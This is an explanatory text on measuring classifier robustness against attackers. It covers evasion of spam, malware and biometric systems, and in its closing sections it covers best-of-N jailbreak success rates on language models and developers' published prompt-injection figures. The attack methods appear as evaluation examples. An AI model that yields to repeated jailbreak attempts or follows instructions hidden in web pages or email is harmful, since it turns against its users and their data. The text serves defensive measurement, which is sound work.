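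The best attack with six changes is the best attack with five plus one more change. The designer can therefore get the score at every budget by going down the list once per message and recording the score after each change.

### A curve from five messages

Suppose a test set contains five spam messages with scores of 0.5, 1.8, 3.2, 3.9 and 4.6. The spammer can make the same four useful changes to each message, which lower its score by 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. The spammer makes them in that order, so the total reduction is 2.0 after one change, 3.5 after two, 4.3 after three and 4.8 after four. The filter passes a message when its score is below zero.

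| | Before the attack | After 1 change | After 2 changes | After 3 changes | After 4 changes | Minimum evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −3.8 | −4.3 | 1 |
| Message 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −1.7 | −2.5 | −3.0 | 1 |
| Message 3 | 3.2 | 1.2 | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.6 | 2 |
| Message 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 3 |
| Message 5 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 4 |
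| Messages caught | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | |

The bottom row is the security evaluation curve. The minimum evasion costs in the last column contain the same information. At a budget of 2, for instance, the filter catches only the messages that cost 3 or 4 changes to get through. For $m$ malicious inputs with minimum evasion costs $c_1,\dots,c_m$, the share caught at budget $b$ is

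$$D(b) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{I}[\,c_i > b\,]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. An input that costs $b$ or less gets through, because the attacker can afford the changes, and an input that costs more does not. An input that the classifier misses even without an attack has a cost of zero. The formula requires a fixed threshold and an exact attack, meaning one that always finds a way past the classifier if the budget allows it.

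Researchers who study image classifiers have other names for the same relation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define a "robustness–perturbation curve" as the share of inputs for which the smallest change that causes an error exceeds the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) describes a robustness curve as the distribution of the shortest distances between a set of inputs and the classifier's decision boundary, where the verdict flips. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, plot the share of errors, so their curve rises with the budget. They also define a margin curve, which counts every input whose verdict the attacker can change. The margin curve starts at zero even if the classifier makes mistakes without an attack, so it can't replace the ordinary test score.

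The formula implies that the curve never rises as the budget grows, that it falls to one half at the median minimum evasion cost, and that the area under it is the mean. In the example, the costs average 2.2, and the shares caught at successive budgets also add up to 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 2.2.

The mean alone can mislead. A filter with costs of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3 has the same mean, but it catches all five messages at a budget of 1 and none at a budget of 3. Biggio and Roli similarly argue that security tests that look only for the smallest successful change give guarantees against an average level of change, whereas the full curve shows how far performance can drop at each budget.

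### Fixing the false positive rate

Suppose the designer makes the filter in the example stricter, so that it blocks every message scoring −0.5 or higher. It then catches 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of the five messages at budgets of 0 to 4, which is one more than before at every budget above zero. But it also blocks legitimate messages that score between −0.5 and 0. If 1 per cent of legitimate messages score at least zero and 4 per cent score at least −0.5, the designer has improved the curve by blocking four times as much legitimate mail.

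To compare classifiers fairly, a designer sets their thresholds so that they all have the same false positive rate, meaning they block the same share of legitimate inputs, and then plots how much malicious input each one catches. An evasion attack doesn't change the legitimate inputs, so each classifier keeps the same threshold for the whole curve. Under poisoning, the classifier itself changes with the attacker's budget, so the designer has to set the threshold again at each point.

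In their PDF experiment, Biggio and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 0.5 per cent and plotted the share of malicious files the classifier missed. Their spam experiment used AUC10%, which covers a range of thresholds. An AUC10% curve multiplied by ten is the average of many curves, each with its own fixed threshold.

This is also why the simulated spammer pushes the score as low as his budget allows. Suppose the spammer in the example may make up to four changes to each message but stops as soon as its score falls below zero. His five messages score −1.5, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4 and −0.2, and the stricter filter catches four of them. If he had made all four changes to every message, the filter would have caught only one.

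### The spam experiment

For their eight spam filters, Biggio and colleagues used the first 20,000 emails, in order of arrival, from TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They extracted words from the emails in the same way as SpamAssassin, a widely used filter. They then made four lists, of the 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words with the highest information gain, which measures how much a word's presence or absence reveals about whether an email is spam. For each list, they trained a support vector machine and a logistic regression filter, using the words as features.

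They trained each filter once and left it unchanged. For each budget, they altered all the spam in the test data by the weight-order rule and measured the AUC10% again. They changed the ones and zeros that represent each email, without writing the altered messages. This shortcut is reasonable for a filter that records only which words occur, because a spammer can add or misspell any word.

By a budget of 50 words, the AUC10% of all eight filters had fallen to zero, which is worse than random guessing. Even with a threshold strict enough to block a tenth of the legitimate mail, the filters caught no spam, so the minimum evasion cost at that threshold was at most 50 words for every spam message in the test.

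Biggio and colleagues recommend the filter that held up best, logistic regression with 20,000 words, because choosing it doesn't reduce ordinary accuracy. They don't investigate why it did better. It may have spread its weights more evenly, so the spammer would gain less from each change. Biggio and Roli describe early defences that relied on this idea. The length of the word list can't be the whole explanation, because the support vector machine with 20,000 words did worse.

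### Classifiers with other features or curved boundaries

An attacker can work down a list of weights when the filter is linear and its features are yes-or-no. In the PDF experiment, each feature instead counted how often a keyword occurred in the file. An attacker can add the same keyword repeatedly, and with a linear classifier each addition lowers the score by the same amount. The simulated attacker therefore added the most effective keyword until its count reached the experiment's cap of 100, then moved on to the next. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get almost any malicious file past the linear support vector machine.

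If the attacker can change every feature freely and his effort is the total amount of change, the minimum effort needed to evade the classifier is the input's score divided by the largest absolute weight, as Göpfert and colleagues show. With the threshold at zero, an input that scores 6 against a classifier whose largest absolute weight is 3 needs 2 units of change to evade it. A designer can then draw the whole curve from the scores, without simulating any attacks.

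Nonlinear classifiers require a search, because the effect of one change depends on the others. Biggio and colleagues use gradient descent. From the current input, they compute the direction in which the score falls fastest and take a small step that way. If the step exceeds the budget, they move back to the budget's limit. They repeat this until the score stops falling. When features can take only whole values, they change the feature with the steepest effect, provided the result is an input the attacker could really produce. The search can stop before it reaches the lowest possible score, which makes the classifier look safer on the curve than it is.

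Software can automate the procedure. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, trains a nonlinear support vector machine on artificial data with two features, each scaled from 0 to 1. The classifier gets 99 of 100 test points right. The program then attacks the test points at budgets from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, where the budget is the maximum straight-line distance a point may move. According to the tutorial, a budget of 0.1 is enough to evade the classifier. Because the program tests no budgets between 0 and 0.1, the curve doesn't show how performance falls in that range, and a designer who cared about small changes would need finer steps there.

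The designer can search once for the smallest successful change to each input and use the formula for $D(b)$, instead of repeating the attack at every budget. Scionis and colleagues build their curves for image classifiers this way. With a fixed threshold and exact attacks, both methods give the same curve, but the single search can't produce an AUC10% curve.

### How precise each point is

Every point on a curve comes from a limited number of test inputs. If a classifier catches a share $D$ of $m$ independent malicious inputs, the standard error of that share is

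$$\sqrt{\frac{D(1-D)}{m}}$$

When the true share is one half, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points with 5,000 malicious inputs, 3 points with 250, and 22 points with the five messages in the example. The errors at different budgets are also correlated, because the designer usually attacks the same inputs each time. A test set with unusually obvious spam will tend to raise the whole curve, so a smooth curve can still be imprecise.

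A very low false positive rate makes the threshold uncertain. In the PDF experiment, each test set had 500 files, about half of them legitimate. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, 250 legitimate files produce roughly one false positive, so the scores of one or two files determined the threshold. Biggio and colleagues repeated the experiment on five random splits of the data and plotted the average, with error bars extending half a standard deviation above and below it.

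The spam experiment used a single split by date, which resembles real use, where a filter trained on old mail has to classify new mail. But one split can't show how much the ranking of the eight filters would change with different training mail. Testing on many emails doesn't show this either, because all the filters were trained on the same 10,000 messages.

Biggio and colleagues expect drawing inputs at random to add little error. They think its bias and variance should be similar to those of cross-validation and other standard resampling methods, and usually negligible compared with the errors caused by too little training data, noisy data or a poorly suited learning algorithm.

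### Limits of the framework

Biggio and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the data. The range of 30 to 50 words is specific to eight filters and 10,000 test emails from TREC 2007. Other emails would have led to different weights and scores, and so to a different curve. The alternative, deriving a classifier's performance under attack mathematically, requires a complete model of the problem and of the attacker's behaviour, which they think may be very hard to develop for real applications.

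Because the framework is meant for every application, it gives only high-level guidance on how to simulate attacks. It requires the designer to state which features the attacker can change, but the designer must work out separately which changes leave a spam message readable or a malicious program working. In the framework's biometric example, the simulated fake fingerprints and faces are perfect copies, which the paper concedes might be too pessimistic.

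Two designers could therefore follow every step correctly and still draw different curves for the same classifier if one lets the attacker change any word and the other forbids changes to the product's name. The chapter on support vector machines partly addresses this in its last step, which repeats the evaluation under different assumptions about what the attacker knows and can do.

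## What should count as attacker effort?

In their spam experiment, Biggio and colleagues measured attacker effort by the number of words changed. Misspelling "cheap" counted as much as adding "meeting", even if one change spoiled the sales pitch and the other did not, and the time the spammer spent finding the right words did not count. With a different unit, the same filters would have had different curves and perhaps a different ranking.

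### Counts, weights and distances

The simplest measure of attacker effort is the number of features changed. A weighted sum, like the one in the 2004 game-theoretic model by Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, gives each change its own weight, so deleting the product's name can count for more than adding a line about a meeting. This reflects a spammer's situation more closely, but the designer has to choose the weights, and curves based on different weights are not comparable.

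When features take a range of values, as the brightness of a pixel does, the designer also needs to measure how far each one moves. Researchers mostly use norms, which turn a list of changes $\boldsymbol\delta = (\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$ into a single number:

$$L_0 = \text{number of } \delta_i \neq 0,\qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2},\qquad L_\infty = \max_i \lvert\delta_i\rvert$$

Here are two ways of altering an image with four pixels:

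| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, −4, 0, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Changing two pixels a lot is a smaller attack than changing many pixels slightly under L0, but it can be a larger one under L2 and L-infinity. In a spam filter that records only which words occur, adding or removing a word changes its feature by exactly 1. Changing 25 words gives an L0 of 25, an L2 of 5 and an L-infinity of 1. L-infinity is useless for such a filter, because a budget of 1 lets the spammer change every word.

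The choice of norm can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose two linear classifiers both give an input a score of 6. Classifier A has weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and classifier B has four weights of 2. If effort is the sum of all the changes, the attacker does best by changing only a feature with the largest weight, and bringing the score to zero takes 2 units against A and 3 against B. Under L-infinity, effort is the largest single change, so the attacker can change all four features at once and needs 6/6 = 1 against A but only 6/8 = 0.75 against B. Early defences relied on spreading the weights evenly, which makes evasion harder under the first measure but easier under L-infinity.

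*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) says that norms became the usual measure of attacker effort because of attacks on images, which aimed to alter the classifier's verdict with changes people could not see. It notes that researchers now dispute whether norms mean much outside images, or even for images.

### The size of a change and the work of finding it

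A curve can plot performance against how much the input changes or against the work the attacker does to find that change. An attacker can often reduce one by increasing the other. In Lowd and Meek's attack on naive Bayes, a spammer who first sent about 62,000 test messages instead of 3,000 had to add only half as many words.

How much the search matters depends on how often the attacker can reuse its result. If finding the words costs $F$, inserting them costs $v$ per message, and the spammer sends $N$ messages, each message costs him

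$$\frac{F}{N} + v$$

An attacker who sends 62,000 test messages to prepare a campaign of a million messages uses about 0.06 test messages for each message in the campaign. An attacker who forges a single invoice for one company must do the whole search for one message. A curve plotted against the number of changed words omits $F$.

Attacker effort should include computation, which is part of the search. Many attacks on neural networks use the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each feature affects the score of each class. The computation needed for the full table grows with the number of features times the number of classes, and Sheatsley and colleagues say that researchers have largely overlooked it. They included computation in their comparison of 576 attacks, most of them new combinations of parts from known attacks. No attack was best in every setting, and the ranking depended on the data,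 the assumptions about the attacker, and whether the classifier had been trained to resist attacks.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) plots attack success against computation. At each step, the attack tries several candidate changes and keeps the best, and the experiment varied the number of candidates. Trying more raised the success rate, but the gain was generally small and shrank beyond a certain number. Where such a curve flattens, more computation no longer helps that attack, although a different attack might still do better.

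Labour is harder to count than queries. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector, and the organizers ranked them by the number of queries they used. The winners used 320, the third-placed contestant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982.

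Ranking the contestants by time spent gives a different order. The winners were a team of two who finished on day 42, which makes 84 person-days. That is seven times the labour of the third-placed contestant, who worked alone and finished on day 12 (the paper says eight times). The fourth-placed team sent its queries automatically and probably did little work by hand. However, person-days overstate the winners' effort, because the pair deliberately waited to see how others did. Because of the scoring rule, they also dropped a planned attack that needed many queries when they saw that the leader had used only a few hundred.

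Money can in principle combine all these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who regards cybercrime as a business. In his view, the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognizable pattern, not calculating an evasive input. But prices change and attackers do not disclose their spending, so a curve measured in dollars requires more guesses than one measured in words.

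### Changes that are possible in practice

A simulated attack often changes the classifier's input numbers directly, and there may be no real object with the resulting numbers. Suppose an intrusion detector uses the number of packets in a connection, the total number of bytes and the average packet size. An attack that raises the average without changing the other two produces numbers that no real traffic can have. An attack is realizable if some working email, program or packet has the resulting numbers.

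This hardly matters for spam filters that only record words, but it does for software. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, where the classifier's numbers are, from the problem space of real objects. They ask the designer of an attack to state four constraints:

- which changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it
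- what the altered object must still do
- whether it would look genuine to a person who inspected it
- which clean-up steps it must survive, such as a program that strips out unused code

Looking genuine matters for phishing too. In a doctoral dissertation on phishing detectors, Yuan found that people were more likely to notice altered phishing pages if the alterations included typos. A misspelling that gets a page past the detector can therefore lose the attacker some victims, and a count of changed words doesn't include that loss.

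Constraints raise the curve, because they take away some of the attacker's best moves. Take the five spam messages from the worked example of how a curve is built, with scores of 0.5, 1.8, 3.2, 3.9 and 4.6, and four useful changes that lower a score by 2.0, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.5. Suppose that the changes worth 2.0 and 0.8 remove something and that the attacker can only add. He is left with reductions of 1.5 and 0.5:

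| Messages caught at a budget of | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four changes allowed | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Only additions allowed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The add-only curve stops falling after two changes because the attacker has run out of useful additions. No number of additions would get the three remaining messages past the filter, so their minimum evasion effort is infinite. A designer who ignored the add-only constraint would wrongly conclude that four changes defeat the filter.

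Real changes also have side effects. Say an attacker wants his program to have a feature with a weight of −1.5. The code that provides it depends on other code, which adds two more features with weights of 0.4 and 0.3. The score falls by only 0.8, although three features have changed. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unplanned additions side-effect features and note that they can help or harm the attack.

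"Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space" tested an attack that only adds code to malicious Android apps. The targets were DREBIN, a linear classifier that detects malware from yes-or-no features such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses it contains, and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. The simulated attacker had complete knowledge of both classifiers and took the added code from harmless apps. This code never ran, so the malware behaved as before.

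After the additions, every malicious app that either classifier had caught evaded it, except those on which the code-editing software crashed. The attacker could only add code, but harmless apps supplied plenty of useful code to add. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, as its designers intended, but this did not necessarily require much more work, because one piece of code can carry many features. Making the changes took less than 100 seconds for most apps and never more than 2,000 seconds, and the finished apps were about as ordinary in size and complexity as those that had evaded DREBIN.

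Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that measuring effort by distance in the feature space overestimated Sec-SVM's robustness. Hardening also lowered detection when there was no attack. Sec-SVM caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69 per cent), while the ordinary classifier caught 5,330 (90 per cent). The running times leave out the labour of building the attack software, which a criminal would have to do once or pay someone else to do.

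A feature-space curve can therefore be too low if the simulated attacker makes impossible changes, or too high if the budget limits something that real attackers can easily get.

### Faking a fingerprint or a face

For some attacks, effort can't be measured in small steps. Biggio and colleagues applied their framework to a system that verifies identity by fingerprint and face. An impostor claims to be a registered user and presents either his own finger and face or one of his own traits and a fake of the user's other trait. Effort is the number of traits he fakes, so the curve has only two points, at zero and one.

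Designers commonly believed that an impostor would have to fake both traits to fool such a system. The way it combines them shows why one may be enough. Each trait gets a score for how well it matches the stored record. The system then compares how likely the two scores are for a genuine user and for an impostor. If the scores are treated as independent, as in this experiment, the system accepts the person when

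$$\frac{p(x_{\text{fing}}\mid \text{genuine})}{p(x_{\text{fing}}\mid \text{impostor})}\times\frac{p(x_{\text{face}}\mid \text{genuine})}{p(x_{\text{face}}\mid \text{impostor})}\ \ge\ t$$

Suppose the threshold $t$ is 100. A copied fingerprint might give a ratio of 5,000, and the impostor's own face a ratio of 0.1. The product is 500, so the system lets him in even though his face is evidence against a match. If he instead copies the face, which gives a ratio of 200, and uses his own fingerprint, which gives 0.01, the product is 2 and the system rejects him.

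The experiment used real match scores from 517 people. To simulate a fake, Biggio and colleagues replaced the impostor's score for one trait with the genuine user's score. They compared false acceptance rates, the share of impostors let in, at a threshold that accepted 90 per cent of genuine users:

| What the impostor fakes | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 |
| The face | 0.10 |
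| The fingerprint | about 0.70 |

The fingerprint presumably mattered more because its scores separated genuine users from impostors more clearly. Each fake counts as one trait, but one is seven times as likely to succeed as the other. A designer would also want to know how hard each is to make, since a photograph of a face may be much easier to get than a mould of a finger.

Replacing the score assumes a perfect fake. This may be too pessimistic, because a real copy can be blurred or incomplete and score lower, so fewer impostors would get in. The usual alternative, making physical fakes and presenting them to the sensors, is laborious. The simulation does not measure how much skill it takes to make a perfect fake.

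### The dispute over mathematical distance

Distances have practical advantages. Two laboratories that test the same classifier on the same images with the same L2 budget can check each other's results, which they could not do if each used its own estimate of an attacker's wages. A distance also allows a worst-case claim: if no change within the budget alters the classification, no attacker limited to that budget can succeed, however clever. Sheatsley and colleagues give a similar reason for studying attackers with full access to the classifier, who can find the smallest changes.

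Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubt that attackers have any reason to stay within a fixed distance of an original input. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need an altered input that people could not distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily, because viewers will put up with that to see the fight. A spammer only needs to deliver an advertisement and can write it from scratch, in which case there is no original from which to measure a distance.

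The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues concerns self-driving cars. Researchers had designed subtle alterations that made image classifiers misread stop signs. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which is easier and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

They also argue that norms are a poor measure of how visible a change is. If an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white one turns black. This is the largest change possible under any of the norms, but a person would hardly notice it. They exempt earlier spam research that limited the number of changed features and gave a realistic reason for the limit.

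To learn what attackers do in practice, Apruzzese and colleagues examined pages that a commercial phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. They went through about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts at evasion. The attackers had used simple tricks that did not require calculating how the detector would respond. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped it on 20.

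This is good evidence that attackers use low-effort methods, but weaker evidence that they don't use sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so it would have excluded any attack good enough to make the detector confident that a page was legitimate. Apruzzese and colleagues also say that they cannot prove how an attacker made a given page.

For network intrusion detectors, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case as the critics. Gradient-based attacks, which calculate how each feature affects the detector's score, are impractical there because outsiders cannot see inside the detector and its features are tightly linked. The paper considers the most practical attack to be simple changes made without any knowledge of the detector.

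Part of this dispute is about how attackers search, and measuring distance does not settle that. A phisher who blurs a logo by guesswork still moves the image some distance, and the classifier may or may not withstand a change of that size. The critics' stronger point is that distance is a very poor measure of the phisher's effort. A distance curve is a sound way to compare classifiers against one precisely defined set of changes, but it misleads when a designer assumes, without checking, that moving an example farther takes more effort, as happened with Sec-SVM.

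### When a language model rewrites the message

Counting changed words made sense when each change took some thought, but the count no longer indicates how much work a message took, because a language model can reword an entire message in response to one request. If it replaces 80 words, that is far more than the 30 to 50 changes that defeated all eight of Biggio and colleagues' filters, yet the spammer has done almost no work. A fluent rewrite can also avoid the typos that make people suspicious. The attack may still be weak, because a model with no information about the filter may choose new words that the filter also associates with spam.

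A better unit would be the cost per delivered message. Suppose sending 1,000 messages costs $0.10 and the filter lets 2 per cent through. The spammer pays half a cent for each of the 20 messages delivered. If rewriting all 1,000 costs another $0.20 and raises the pass rate to 30 per cent, he pays $0.30 for 300 messages, or a tenth of a cent each. The cost per delivery falls by 80 per cent even though his total bill triples. These numbers are invented, and a designer would have to measure the pass rates for a particular filter and model.

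The text may also be a small part of the attacker's cost. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of defence at Facebook, of which classifying a post's content is the last. The others detect automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour, and rewording the post doesn't get past them. If the accounts needed for the 1,000 messages cost $5, the total with rewriting is $5.30. A filter that forced the spammer to rewrite every message three times instead of once would add only $0.40, while doubling the price of accounts would add $5.

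## How does the curve look when effort means repeated attempts?

A spammer with a language model can generate a hundred rewrites of a message almost as easily as one, and send them until one gets through. Effort is then counted in attempts, and each point on the curve shows how much malicious input the classifier still blocks after $k$ attempts at each input. A fixed spam filter always gives a message the same verdict, so the spammer needs a new version for each attempt. But a language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a harmful request once and answer it the next time.

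### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt on one input succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of the next. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts in a row all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$, the attacker has a 9.6 per cent chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63 per cent chance within 100.

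A test set contains many inputs, and some are harder to get through than others. If input $i$ has probability $p_i$, the attack success rate (ASR) after $k$ attempts on each of $m$ inputs is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^k$$

The sum divided by $m$ is the share still blocked, which is the security evaluation curve. The average $p$ is not enough to calculate it. In each of these three invented test sets, 1 per cent of single attempts succeed:

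| Attempts per input | Every input has p = 0.01 | A tenth have p = 0.1, the rest 0 | p varies smoothly, as Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 50% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 91% |

In the second set, the attacker soon succeeds with the vulnerable tenth of inputs and never with the rest. For a given average $p$, the success rate is highest when every input has the same $p$, so putting the average into the single-input formula can overestimate the risk but not underestimate it.

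The last column uses a Beta distribution, a common way to describe probabilities that vary from case to case. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and its average is $a/(a+b)$. The density at $p$ is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. Multiplying it by $(1-p)^k$ only adds $k$ to the second exponent, so the average of $(1-p)^k$ has an exact formula:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(k)=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+k)}{\Gamma(a+b+k)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,k^{-a}$$

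Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. When $a=1$, the share still blocked is $b/(b+k)$, or 99/199 after 100 attempts in the table.

For large $k$, the share still blocked falls roughly as $k^{-a}$. Ten times as many attempts cut it to a tenth of its previous level if $a$ is 1, about a third if $a$ is 0.5, and only about 70 per cent if $a$ is 0.15. After many attempts, most of the inputs still blocked have a $p$ very close to zero, and a small $a$ means there are many such inputs.

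### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A designer who has recorded at least $k$ attempts on each input does not need a model of $p$. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, estimates the chance of success within $k$ attempts as the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the record include a success. If one of ten recorded attempts succeeded, a random five include it half the time, so the estimate for five attempts is 50 per cent. This method cannot estimate success for more attempts than were recorded.

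In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts by fitting a Beta distribution to only 100 attempts per request. "Best-of-N" means that the attacker makes $N$ attempts and needs only one to succeed. They used 159 harmful requests from the public benchmark HarmBench, three automated attack programs, two language models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges that decide whether a reply counts as harmful. For each of the twelve combinations of attack program, model and judge, they ran 10,000 attempts per request, enough to measure the actual success rate at 1,000 attempts accurately.

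Their main method takes the success rate measured at $n$ attempts and uses the fitted $a$ to extend it to $N$:

$$1-\mathrm{ASR}(N)\approx\big(1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

The predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true $p$, was off by 12.04 points. If all 100 attempts on a request fail, the simpler method sets $p$ to zero and predicts that the request will never succeed. But if $p$ were 0.001, all 100 attempts would still fail about nine times in ten, and an attacker with 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once 63 per cent of the time.

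In the worst of the twelve cases, the true rate was 88.6 per cent and the Beta method predicted 82.5. Feng and colleagues note that the method underestimates the rate more often than it overestimates it, and underestimates are more dangerous for a defender. The Beta distribution passed their statistical checks in nine of the twelve cases. In the other three, the results were borderline or an unusually large share of the requests had a $p$ close to 0 or 1.

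A Beta distribution also assumes that no request has a $p$ of exactly zero, so it predicts that every request eventually gets through. The paper extends the model so that a share $\pi$ of requests can never succeed, and the success rate then levels off at $1-\pi$. A test cannot prove that a request belongs to this group, because a request that keeps failing may only need more attempts.

The ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, as scored by one of the judges, the fitted distributions imply that one attack program succeeds on about 27 per cent of single attempts and another on about 15 per cent. The second program had overtaken the first by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93 per cent of the requests, against 75 per cent for the first.

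The measured success rate also depends on the judge. For one pairing of attack program and model, it was 97.6 per cent after 1,000 attempts with one judge and 88.0 per cent with the other. A judge's mistakes accumulate over repeated attempts, as successes do. If a judge wrongly counted one harmless reply in 1,000 as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear to fail on 63 per cent of requests within 1,000 attempts.

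### How many attempts an attacker needs

A designer can also read the curve the other way round and ask how many attempts it takes to reach a chosen success rate $\tau$. Feng and colleagues call this number Budget@τ. Solving their prediction formula for the number of attempts gives

$$\text{Budget@}\tau\approx n\left(\frac{1-\mathrm{ASR}(n)}{1-\tau}\right)^{1/a}$$

They tested it in three cases, using 200 attempts per request to predict how many attempts an attacker would need to succeed on 95 per cent of requests. The predictions were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These are fairly short extrapolations, and longer ones depend heavily on $a$. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 80 per cent of requests within 100 attempts. To reach 95 per cent, the share still blocked has to fall from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, a quarter of its present level. That takes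 1,600 attempts if $a$ is 0.5 and 3,200 if it is 0.4.

The paper's formula implies that when $a$ is small, risk grows slowly and a large budget is needed, but the paper describes the opposite. For example, if more than 5 per cent of the requests can never succeed, Budget@95% is infinite.

### Attackers who learn and defenders who block

All these formulas assume independent attempts, which is reasonable for a program that generates variations at random and ignores the classifier's replies. An attacker who learns from the replies does better. If his chance of success starts at 1 per cent and rises by one point with each attempt, he has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding within ten attempts, compared with 9.6 per cent if it stays at 1 per cent. Lowd and Meek's spammer used the verdicts on earlier messages to choose later ones, so his thousands of messages were steps in a single search rather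 than independent attempts.

*Cortex* counts an adaptive attack with several steps as one trial with its own fixed budget. Under this rule, "ten attempts" means ten complete searches, each of which may involve many messages. Two developers who count attempts differently can publish very different curves for the same safeguard.

Blocking repeat offenders can leave the curve unchanged but raise the price of each attempt. Suppose a service closes an account after ten failed attempts, and $p$ is 0.01. An attacker with one account then has a 9.6 per cent chance of success. With ten accounts, he can make 100 attempts and has a 63 per cent chance, but he has to pay for the accounts. If the service links the accounts, or uses the failed attempts to improve its classifier, later attempts have a lower $p$ and the formula overestimates his chance of success.

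Closing accounts is less effective against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The account that system runs under belongs to the victim, and the attacker may not need one.

### What developers publish

The AI company Anthropic includes attempt-based figures for prompt injection in its system cards, the documents that describe how it tested each model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7, 33.6 and 63 per cent after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. For Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, VentureBeat gives 17.8 per cent after one attempt and 78.6 per cent after 200. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*,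 gives results for two later models on another benchmark. The last column here applies the single-input formula to each one-attempt figure:

| Model | Success after 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Success if every input had the same p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% |
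| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The reported rates are all lower than the formula predicts, so either the inputs differed in difficulty or the attempts were not independent. The Opus 4.5 figures are close to what would happen if 37 per cent of the inputs were impossible to get through and the rest had a $p$ of 0.075, which gives 4.7, 34 and 63 per cent. In that case, more attempts would not raise the success rate. But a distribution with many very small values of $p$ could fit about as well, and then the rate would keep rising; three data points are too few to distinguish these two cases.

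Stopping at 15 attempts leaves even more uncertainty. If attempts on Opus 5 were independent, the easiest inputs would be broken first, so the success rate per attempt on the remaining inputs could only decline. The cumulative success rate after 100 attempts would then be between 2 and about 12 per cent.

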